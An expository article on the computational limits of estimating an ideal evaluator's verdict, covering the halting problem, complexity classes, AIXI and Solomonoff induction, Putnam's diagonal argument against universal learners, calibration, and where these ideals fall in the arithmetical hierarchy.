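# Computational limits on approximating an unbounded evaluator's verdict

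## What is an unbounded evaluator's verdict, and what counts as estimating it?

An unbounded evaluator is an ideal judge of actions that has no limit on computation. It exists only as a mathematical definition. For each action open to an agent, it returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, or a number such as the reward the agent should expect. A bounded agent is an ordinary program on an ordinary machine. It has to act by some deadline, and the answer it has by then is its estimate of the verdict. Computability theory studies what programs can do at all, and complexity theory studies what they can do quickly. Results from these fields show limits on how good the estimate can be.

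The rules of chess, for example, allow only finitely many games, so a judge with unlimited time could play out every continuation and return "wins", "draws" or "loses" for each move. A player with three minutes on the clock explores a tiny fraction of those continuations and guesses the verdict. The player can see the whole board and knows all the rules, and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them.

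Unlimited computation alone would not solve most practical problems. Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. A driver also does not know what the lorry ahead will do, and more computation cannot supply that fact. An agent can lack facts without lacking computation, and vice versa. A limit is computational if it remains once the agent has every relevant fact.

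### A bet on a program

A simple bet isolates that remainder. The agent receives the complete text of an n-bit computer program that takes no input, so nothing about the program is hidden. The agent must bet on whether the program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong bet pays 0, and the evaluator's verdict on each bet is its payoff.

The timed bet asks whether the program halts within $2^n$ steps. The verdict is computable, because the evaluator can run the program for that many steps, but this can take impractically long. At a billion steps a second, checking a 60-bit program could take about 36 years, and checking an 80-bit program could take about 38 million.

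The open bet drops the time limit: does the program ever halt? Running it now helps on one side only. If it halts, a patient agent will see it halt, but if it never does, there is no moment at which the agent can stop watching and be sure. (A bookmaker would have the same trouble, since there is no date on which to pay out on "never halts". The verdict is a matter of definition, and nobody needs to be able to settle it.)

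A program can test the whole numbers one by one against an inequality and halt at the first number that fails. For a certain inequality, every number passes exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, is true. For more than a century and a half, anyone could have read this short program in full, but no one could have said for certain whether it would ever halt. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), refers to the AI company Anthropic's proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis in November 2026. The program therefore never halts, and this was already the unbounded evaluator's verdict in 1859.

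In the reactive bet, the program contains a copy of the agent's betting procedure, runs it, and halts exactly when the agent bets that the program won't halt. The verdict depends on the estimate, so the agent loses whichever way it bets.

### Programs, halting and oracles

A program is a finite text of instructions in some fixed language. The choice of language hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts that several mathematicians, including Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel, independently arrived at precise definitions of "computable" in the 1930s, and that these definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Alan Turing's definition used an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time.

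A question is computable if a single program halts on every instance of it with the right answer. For any one program, either "it halts" or "it never halts" is true, so a one-line program that prints the true answer exists. The halting problem is to find a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, and a short argument proves this impossible.

Suppose a program H could do it. Given any program p and any input x, H always stops, and it correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for p running on x. Use H to build another program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and works as follows:

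1. Run H on the question of whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If the output is "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If the output is "runs forever", stop at once.

Suppose q is run on its own text. If H outputs "halts", q loops forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops, so H was wrong again. So H cannot exist. For any program that always gives some answer, the same argument constructs a particular case where that answer is false, using only a few extra lines of code. Proofs that build a case that does the opposite of what a predictor predicts are called diagonal arguments. The reactive bet is the same construction applied to an agent.

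Textbooks usually credit the proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the term "halting problem" nor this argument in his 1936 paper. Turing's machines run forever by design, printing the digits of a number. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, calls a machine "circular" if it writes only finitely many of those digits, and proves that no machine can tell the circular machines from the rest. He also proves that no machine can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a question equivalent to the halting problem. The familiar self-referential proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, since he supplied nearly all of the ingredients.

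The theorem shows that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Many programs still obviously halt or obviously loop forever, and software tools prove termination for large pieces of real code.

Theorists often reason about what would follow without the barrier by using an oracle, an imagined device that answers one fixed kind of question in a single step. An agent with an oracle for the halting problem wins every open bet on an ordinary program. But it cannot win every bet on programs that can consult the same oracle, because the three-step construction works unchanged against any H equipped with that oracle. Unlimited evaluators therefore differ in strength, and some verdicts are harder to compute than the halting problem.

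### Fast enough

Being computable is a very weak guarantee, as the timed bet shows. Complexity theory also considers how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input, usually in the worst case for each length. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For n = 60, $n^3$ is 216,000, while $2^n$ is about a billion billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the accepted formal stand-in for "feasible". The match is rough, since an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but hopelessly slow. But the definition is robust, because changing the programming language or the type of machine rarely changes whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time.

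Four classes of yes-or-no questions come up repeatedly:

- P contains the questions that some program answers in polynomial time, such as whether two numbers have a common factor.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time, such as whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true.
- PSPACE contains the questions that some program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
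- EXP contains the questions that some program can answer in at most $2^{n^k}$ steps for some fixed k.

Each class contains the one before it, and variants of the bet on a program fall into several of them. The original bet, with its limit of $2^n$ steps, is in EXP. With a limit of $n^3$ steps instead, the question is in P, because running the program is a feasible test. In another variant, the program can guess freely as it runs, and the question is whether some series of guesses leads it to accept its input within $t$ steps, where $t$ is written as a row of $t$ ones. This question is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

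The timed bet is provably outside P, and the proof relies on no conjecture. A diagonal argument with a time limit shows that EXP contains questions outside P, and the timed bet is one of the hardest questions in EXP. At least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must therefore add new questions, but nobody has proved which. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson describes as a long-standing warm-up for the main problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that P ≠ NP does not follow automatically from it.

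### The standard evaluator

The evaluator is easy to describe for a bet on a program. For actions in general, where the agent does not know what sort of world it is in, the literature mostly uses AIXI, an evaluator that Hutter proposed. Its definition has four parts and starts with a way of predicting data.

Fix a universal machine U, one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior M(x), after Ray Solomonoff, is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

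$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,x\sqsubseteq U(p)}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x (counting each only up to the point where x appears), and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that the coin flips spell out p. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short explanations of the data count for most. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1), the probability of x followed by a 1, divided by M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one.

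Solomonoff regarded this as an ideal predictor because of a convergence theorem. Suppose some computable probability rule μ generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Hutter gives a bound of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant, on the expected squared gap between M's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time. For a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, the bound is about 35 even over an infinite future, so the gaps must shrink towards zero.

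No program computes M exactly, but a program can approximate it from below by running all programs side by side and, whenever one of them prints x, adding its share to a running total. The total only rises, and it converges to M(x). Knowing how much remains to be added would require knowing which of the programs still running will eventually print x, which is the halting problem again. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that a forecaster who must announce a prediction therefore cannot wait for the limit, and has to stop at some stage and use the current approximation.

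M describes data that an observer passively watches. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees. In each cycle t it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts, given the actions so far. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the mixture over environments as

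$$\xi(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})$$

where $e_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the percepts and actions before cycle t. The double bar marks the actions as given; the mixture does not try to predict them. The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and each has a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to at most one. In Hutter's version the weight of an environment halves with every extra bit in the program that describes it. In words, ξ is the average forecast of all such environments, with simple ones counting for more. As percepts come in, the environments that gave them low probability lose their influence.

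Next comes the value of a way of acting. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after each possible history. Its value in environment ν, after a history h that ends just before cycle t, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\parallel a_{1:m})$$

The discount weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much a reward in cycle k counts, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from t onwards. To calculate the value, we multiply the discounted reward of every possible future up to cycle m by that future's probability, add up the results, and let m grow. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The value of a single action a, written $V^*_\nu(ha)$, is the best value any policy can reach if it takes a next.

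AIXI is the agent that picks the action with the highest value under the mixture:

$$a^{\text{AIXI}}(h)=\arg\max_{a}V^*_{\xi}(ha)$$

The verdict on an action is then the number $V^*_\xi(ha)$. If the agent lives only until cycle m and counts all rewards equally, the choice written out in full is

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m})$$

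This has the same structure as the chess tree, with the agent's choices (the maxima) alternating with the environment's responses (the sums). With two actions and two percepts per cycle, thirty cycles give $4^{30} = 2^{60}$ futures, the same number as in the timed bet. Each future also requires a value of ξ, which no program can compute exactly.

Leike and Hutter use the name AIMU for the agent that runs the same maximisation with the true environment μ in place of ξ. AIMU does better than AIXI because it has the facts about the environment. A bounded agent with the same history and prior as AIXI does worse than AIXI because it lacks the computation.

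AIXI's status as the ideal is open to dispute because its weights depend on the choice of U. Sterkenburg reports that many people see this dependence as a main challenge for the whole approach. The weights that two universal machines give the same string can differ by any factor. We can study estimation without settling that dispute, because once U is fixed, the verdict on every action is a definite number, and we can ask how close a bounded agent can get to it.

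### What makes an estimate good

"Close" has several meanings, and a limit on one kind of accuracy may be no limit on another. Write V(a) for the verdict on action a and E(a) for the agent's estimate. Results about estimation use at least these standards:

1. Exact in every case: E(a) = V(a) for every action in every situation.
2. Within an additive error ε: E(a) and V(a) never differ by more than ε.
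3. Within a ratio c of the best: the action that the agent picks is worth at least 1/c times the best one available.
4. Right on most cases: E(a) = V(a) except in a small fraction of cases, given some stated way of drawing the cases.
5. Lowest average Brier score: for yes-or-no verdicts, the agent states a probability p, the score is $(p-\text{outcome})^2$ with the outcome counted as 0 or 1, and a lower average is better.
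6. Right ranking: whenever V(a) is greater than V(b), E(a) is greater than E(b).

An agent can be right on most cases without examining any of them. If 90 of every 100 programs in a batch halt, an agent that always bets on "halts" is right 90% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, is slightly more discriminating. On this batch, an agent that always states probability 1 averages 0.10, and one that always states 0.9 averages 0.09. An agent that knew which programs halt and stated 1 or 0 accordingly would score 0. Both measures depend on the mix of programs, so an agent that scores well on one batch can score badly on another.

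A bound on additive error also limits how bad the resulting choice can be. If every estimate is within ε of its verdict and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, that action is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, because the best action may be underestimated by ε and the chosen one overestimated by ε. Leike and Hutter measure the quality of the choice directly, calling an agent ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the optimum. This standard is attractive partly because the agent doesn't have to work out which of two nearly tied actions is better. When two actions have exactly the same value, either is a correct choice, but finding out that they are tied can be very hard.

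An estimate can also be badly wrong about values and still lead to the right action. Here are two actions and two agents who estimate their values:

| | Verdict | First agent's estimate | Second agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Action B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The first agent is off by 0.50 and 0.60, and correctly picks A. The second is off by only 0.06 on each, and picks B. B's true value is 0.10 lower than A's, which is within the limit of 2ε = 0.12. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor, never changes the choice, but small errors in opposite directions can. Hutter relies on this in defining AIXI. His formula leaves out a normalising denominator, so its values are not true expected rewards, but the missing factor is the same for every action, so the same action still has the highest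 value.

Ranking is not always the easier task. In the open bet, one of the two bets is worth 1 and the other 0, so ranking them correctly requires deciding whether the program halts. An estimate with additive error smaller than one half is also enough to decide this, by rounding. So is a ratio guarantee for any finite c, because the losing bet is worth 0, which is less than 1/c. The halting theorem therefore rules out four of the six standards for the open bet, leaving only accuracy on most cases and the average Brier score as possible goals for an agent.

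## Can one computable agent learn to predict every computable sequence of verdicts?

An agent that cannot work out verdicts one at a time might still learn to predict them from earlier ones. Suppose the verdicts form a fixed sequence of bits, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". At each step, the agent sees the bits so far, states a probability that the next one is 1, and then sees that bit. For the timed bet, the sequence could list all programs in order of length, with a 1 for each program that halts within its limit.

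A program can print that sequence, so it is computable. The matching sequence for the open bet is not computable, and no computable agent can learn it. If an agent eventually gave every actual bit a probability above one half, a program could store the early bits and then print whichever bit the agent considered more likely, which would make the sequence computable. The remaining question is whether one agent can eventually learn every computable sequence if each forecast can take any finite amount of time.

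### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that none does. His target was the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam thought that a machine following such rules would have to be the cleverest possible learner, and he found the consequence incredible: "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)." Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the two conditions that Putnam placed on it:

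- Universality: on every computable sequence, the probability that the agent gives to the actual next bit eventually rises above one half and stays there.
- Computability: some program computes the agent's probabilities. (Putnam's own wording is a little weaker and more awkward. Later writers use this form.)

No agent meets both. Take any computable agent A and build a sequence as follows:

1. Run A on the empty record to get its probability that the first bit is 1.
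2. If that probability is below one half, make the bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Run A on the record so far, set the next bit by the same rule, and repeat forever.

A gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so A never learns it. The sequence is computable because the three steps form a program that calls A as a subroutine, and A always finishes. A therefore fails the universality condition.

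As an example, let A follow past frequency. After n bits, k of them 1s, it states a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) that the next bit is 1. The first five steps go like this:

| Record so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability A gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sequence keeps alternating forever. Over these five bits, the frequency rule has an average Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always answering one half.

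An agent that guesses 0 first and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit predicts this alternating sequence perfectly. Its own defeating sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., which the frequency rule learns easily. So the argument produces a different defeating sequence for each agent, each easy for some other agent, rather than one computable sequence that no agent can predict. Adding A's defeating sequence to A as a special case gives a new agent, which has a new defeating sequence.

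Someone with A's code could also write out as much of the sequence as they liked before A made any forecasts, so the sequence doesn't need to react to anything. The same construction works against agents with a time limit, if computing the sequence can take somewhat longer than that limit.

Carnap replied that no physicist would take seriously the sort of pattern Putnam had in mind, such as one in which exactly the prime-numbered positions have some property. Carnap would consider only laws in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. This narrows the task a lot, but the alternating sequence follows such a law, and the frequency rule still fails to predict it.

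Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories and, at each point, use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that the method depends on an outside supply of theories. If a program generates the supply, the diagonal argument applies to the program and method together. If no program could generate it, then Putnam has allowed the scientists an uncomputable resource that he denied to Carnap's machine. This reply seems decisive, and it means that the limit applies to any fixed, computable way of learning, not just to those that use probabilities.

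### Nearly as good as the best of a pool

An agent can still do nearly as well as the best predictor in any pool that it can run. The usual measure is log loss. An agent that gave the actual bit a probability p loses $-\log_2 p$. It loses 1 bit for a forecast of one half, nothing for certainty in the right answer, and a great deal for near-certainty in the wrong one. Predictor i's total loss on a string x is $-\log_2\mu_i(x)$, where $\mu_i(x)$ is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive bits of x.

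A Bayesian mixture averages the predictors in the pool as AIXI's mixture averages environments, with a positive starting weight $w_i$ for each:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\mu_i(x)$ for every i. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu_i(x)\;-\log_2 w_i$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, so the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with predictor $i$, is at most $-\log_2 w_i$. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source.

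Suppose the pool contains the frequency rule with weight 7/8 and the alternating predictor with weight 1/8. On the five bits 01010, the frequency rule's probabilities multiply to 1/60, a loss of about 5.9 bits. The alternating predictor loses nothing. The mixture gives the string a probability of 1/8 + 7/480, or about 0.14, and loses 2.8 bits, just under its limit of 3 bits. After these five bits, the alternating predictor has about 90% of the weight.

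When a member of the pool predicts the sequence with certainty, the mixture's errors are also limited. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) states that the probabilities the mixture puts on wrong bits add up over all time to at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that member's starting weight. For a starting weight of $2^{-100}$, this limit is about 69.

The pool can include every computable predictor, because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers, so each can have a positive weight. The resulting mixture satisfies Putnam's universality condition, and therefore it is not computable and does not belong to its own pool. If it were computable, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which it lost at least one bit at every step. Some predictor in the pool predicts that sequence with certainty and loses nothing. If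 that predictor's weight is 1/1000, the regret bound limits the mixture's regret to 9.97 bits, but after ten steps its regret would be at least 10 bits, which is a contradiction.

The first obstacle to programming the mixture is that no program can print a complete list of the predictors. A program belongs on the list only if it gives a forecast for every possible record. Suppose a program could print the complete list. Then we could define a new predictor that, on the record of n ones, gives a different probability from the nth predictor on the list. The new predictor also gives a forecast for every record, so it belongs on the list, but it differs from every predictor there.

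### Predictors that may fall silent

Ray Solomonoff in 1964, and Leonid Levin more rigorously a few years later, avoided this obstacle by allowing programs that may stop answering. Listing all programs is easy when nobody has to check that each one keeps answering. If a program stops, the probabilities it gives the two possible next bits can add up to less than one, and a rule that allows this is called a semimeasure. The diagonal construction no longer yields a contradiction, because the next forecast it needs may never arrive.

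This larger class does contain a mixture of all its members, called the Solomonoff prior M. M learns every computable sequence, and the regret bound limits how many bits it can predict badly. If a program of Q bits prints the sequence, M gives any initial stretch of it a probability of at least $2^{-Q}$. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each successive bit, so it at least halves whenever M gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most Q times.

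However, Q can be large. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) considers predicting a person whose brain takes $10^{14}$ bits to describe. Over an 80-year life, that allows about 40,000 surprises a second, so the guarantee is useless in practice. He also notes that the predictor can never determine that the surprises are over.

M is also not a computable agent. A program can approach M(x) from below, but a forecast is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers may go up or down. Sterkenburg has a short proof that no program can approach the forecasts from below either. If one could, another program could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passes one half, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. The bound would always pass one half eventually, because M learns to predict an unbroken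 run of 1s. The sequence would be computable, yet M would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, and M can make only finitely many such errors on a computable sequence.

More computing power does not remove the problem. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same obstacle returns with any deterministic oracle, one that always answers a given question the same way. An agent with a strong enough oracle can compute M's forecasts, but it cannot compute the best mixture over everything that can use that oracle.

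### Powerful predictors are complicated

No computable agent learns every computable sequence, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no short, elegant computable agent learns even all the reasonably simple ones. His agents predict 0 or 1 outright, and an agent learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and an agent's complexity is defined similarly.

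Legg begins with the diagonal argument. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The program for that sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it has to learn.

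(Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always answers 0 learns any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by zeros.)

Predictors of roughly the minimum size exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. Legg's predictor has h built in. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed past the end of the record, then copies the next bit from one that agrees with the record. After enough bits, only the h endless programs print that far, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. Storing h takes about n bits. For each n, h is a definite number, so the predictor exists, but no general method computes h.

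Beyond a certain complexity, it is also impossible to find such a predictor by mathematical proof. Suppose a consistent formal system contained a proof that some program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search through all the system's proofs for one of this kind and print the predictor it certifies. The search program needs to contain little more than the number n, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. But the predictor it prints would have complexity at least about n, which for large n is more than such a short program can produce. So no such proof exists for large n, even though the predictors do. Legg estimates that the threshold is around n = 1000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

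The difficulty comes entirely from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program prints within $2^n$ steps, for all large enough n. The timed bet's sequence easily qualifies. The nth program on the list is about $\log_2 n$ bits long, so its time limit is about n steps, and a program can print the first n verdicts in roughly $n^2$ steps. But Legg's predictor is itself too slow to be practical. Before predicting the 31st bit, it runs about two billion programs for about two billion steps each, which would take well over a century at a billion steps a second.

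### Forecasts that only need to be calibrated

Instead of learning each bit, an agent might aim only for calibration, which is what we usually ask of weather forecasters. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Stricter versions also require this on selected days, such as every second day, or every day after a dry one. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sets of forecasts that pass such a test on the same sequence must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the agreed values as the objective probabilities for that sequence, given the information the forecasters use.

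But no forecaster passes on every sequence. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) let the true chance of rain each day be a fixed function of the forecast that never equals the forecast. Dawid and others used a simpler rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. This is Putnam's sequence again. The frequency rule looks fine at first on its alternating sequence, since its forecasts approach one half and half of the bits are 1s. But the bits are all 1s on days when the forecast is below one half and all 0s on the other days, so the forecasts in each group are off by about a half.

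Putnam's construction defeats one forecaster at a time, but some sequences defeat all computable forecasters at once. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many such sequences. None is computable, because every computable sequence has a computable forecaster that predicts it perfectly. Dawid replied that they must still be rare in some sense, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of them probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, answers that they are typical in the topological sense. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by a block of any length. Whatever the other player does, one player can always add a block long enough to push the forecaster's average error, on either its high or its low forecasts, back to a quarter or more.

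An ordinary program with a supply of coin flips can produce these sequences. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a program that, with a probability as close to one as desired, prints an infinite sequence on which every computable forecaster fails, including those that randomise. For each forecaster, there is a computable way to select days on which its average error keeps returning to at least 1/16. Plain coin flips would not defeat every forecaster, because one that always predicts a probability of one half is calibrated on them. V'yugin's program must also have some chance of stopping, because if it were certain to print forever, its probabilities would be computable, and a forecaster that stated them would be calibrated.

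### What the uncomputable ideal is good for

M learns to predict only what computable sources produce, so calling it universal needs some justification. Schervish remarked that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg takes this remark as a reason to compare M with the prediction methods statisticians can use. The regret bound also holds on uncomputable sequences, so M never does much worse than any computable method, even on sequences that all of them predict badly.

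Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on the subject, say that Solomonoff's theory may solve the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the theory a promising universal solution but grants that the arguments have probably not yet convinced the scientific world. Critics object that M is not computable, and supporters answer that programs can approximate it. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for practical systems. Critics also object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, and supporters answer that the different versions of M converge as data accumulate.

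Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction cannot both rely on computable approximations and claim that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the long run. After ten zeros, a prior based on one machine may favor another zero, while a prior based on a different machine favors a one. With the exact priors, such disagreements fade as data accumulate, because each prior gives weight to every hypothesis that the other does. Computable approximations leave out some hypotheses, and two that leave out different ones may never agree.

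Sterkenburg's own doubts go further. If a program decides when each approximation to M is good enough to act on, then the whole procedure is a computable agent and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program can decide this, then no computable agent can use M to predict. Dropping the computability requirement doesn't help M either, because we could then use the plain mixture over all computable predictors, which gives probabilities that add up to one. M is also a poor target, because the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. For any such method, we can choose a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation to M.

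These objections seem right about M as a guide to building predictors. They matter less for M as part of the definition of an unbounded evaluator, which nobody has to run. The regret bound also holds in full for any pool of predictors that an agent can run. A mixture of a million computable predictors at equal weight is itself computable, and its total loss never exceeds that of the best predictor in the pool by more than 20 bits. The mixture needs about a million times as much computation as a typical member, and the bound is not useful on a sequence that none of the million can predict.

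## How far from computable is the ideal verdict, and how often must an estimate be wrong?

No program computes the Solomonoff prior, its forecasts or AIXI's values, but some of these are much further from computable than others. For some uncomputable verdicts, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, while for others no program can do this. Logicians measure how far a question is from computable with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions.

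### Counting quantifiers

The open bet is on whether there is a number t such that the program halts within t steps. A computer can test any particular t, so the question has the form "is there a t that passes this computable test?" Questions of this form make up the level $\Sigma_1$. Trying each t in turn will eventually confirm that the program halts if it does, but can never confirm that it doesn't.

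"The program never halts" means that for every t, the program is still running after t steps. It puts one "for every" in front of a computable test, which places it in $\Pi_1$, where a search can confirm only a "no". Alternating the two quantifiers gives harder questions:

| Question about a program | Form of the definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt? | there is a time | $\Sigma_1$ |
| Does it halt on every input? | for every input, there is a time | $\Pi_2$ |
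| Does it halt on only finitely many inputs? | there is a bound such that, for every larger input and every time | $\Sigma_2$ |
| Does it halt on all but finitely many inputs? | there is a bound such that, for every larger input, there is a time | $\Sigma_3$ |

Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row count as one, because a single quantifier can range over pairs of numbers. A question belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it has both a $\Sigma_n$ definition and a $\Pi_n$ definition. $\Delta_1$ contains exactly the computable questions, since a program can search for a "yes" and a "no" at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed.

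Each level also corresponds to an oracle. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can answer exactly the $\Delta_2$ questions. To answer all the $\Delta_3$ questions, a program needs an oracle for the halting problem of programs that have a halting oracle.

### Guesses that settle without notice

$\Delta_2$ can also be described without oracles, as the class of limit computable questions. A question is limit computable if some program, given the question and a stage number k, outputs a guess, and the guesses eventually settle on the right answer as k increases. Leike and Hutter describe such a program as an anytime algorithm, which the user can stop at any moment to take the current guess.

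The open bet has a simple anytime algorithm, which outputs "never halts" at every stage until the program halts, and "halts" from then on. The output changes at most once and is eventually correct for every program. But the algorithm never indicates when an output of "never halts" is final, and no improved version could always do so, because that would solve the halting problem.

Whether a program halts on every input is not limit computable. Take any guessing method G, and build a program q that can read its own code. On input n, q runs G on the question of whether q halts on every input, and halts as soon as G guesses "no" at stage n or later. If G settles on "yes", then q runs forever on every large enough n, so the right answer is "no". If G settles on "no", then q halts on every input, so the right answer is "yes". So G either settles on the wrong answer about q or never settles.

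For a numerical verdict f(x), the hierarchy classifies the question of whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction. A number is limit computable if some program produces successive approximations that converge to it. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because it could not otherwise guide practical work. This is a weak requirement, since an agent with a deadline gets an estimate of a limit-computable verdict but no bound on the estimate's error.

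### Where the Solomonoff prior falls

Whether M(x) exceeds a given fraction is a $\Sigma_1$ question, because a program can approach M(x) from below. The forecasts M(x1)/M(x) are one step harder, because no program can approach them from below. They are still limit computable, because the approximations of M(x1) and M(x) both converge and M(x) is never zero, so the ratio of the approximations converges too.

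The measure mixture, a natural refinement of M, is much harder to compute than M. It counts only the programs that print x and then keep printing forever, leaving out those that stop printing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for some universal machines, no program can approach the measure mixture even in the limit.

The proof can use a program $p_n$ for each n, which prints a short label containing n, then runs the nth program on one input after another and prints a 0 each time that program halts. $p_n$ prints forever exactly when the nth program halts on every input, and only then does its weight count towards the measure mixture. The universal machine in the proof makes it possible to isolate this weight by comparing the probabilities of two strings. Anyone who could approach the mixture in the limit could therefore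 also determine, in the limit, whether each program halts on every input.

### Why exact AIXI is harder

Leike and Hutter place AIXI in the hierarchy as follows. Each entry is an upper bound, and the last column covers the ε-optimal agents defined earlier.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, which knows its true environment | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) |
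| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) |

(The AIMU row assumes that the environment never ends and that the discount weights are computable.)

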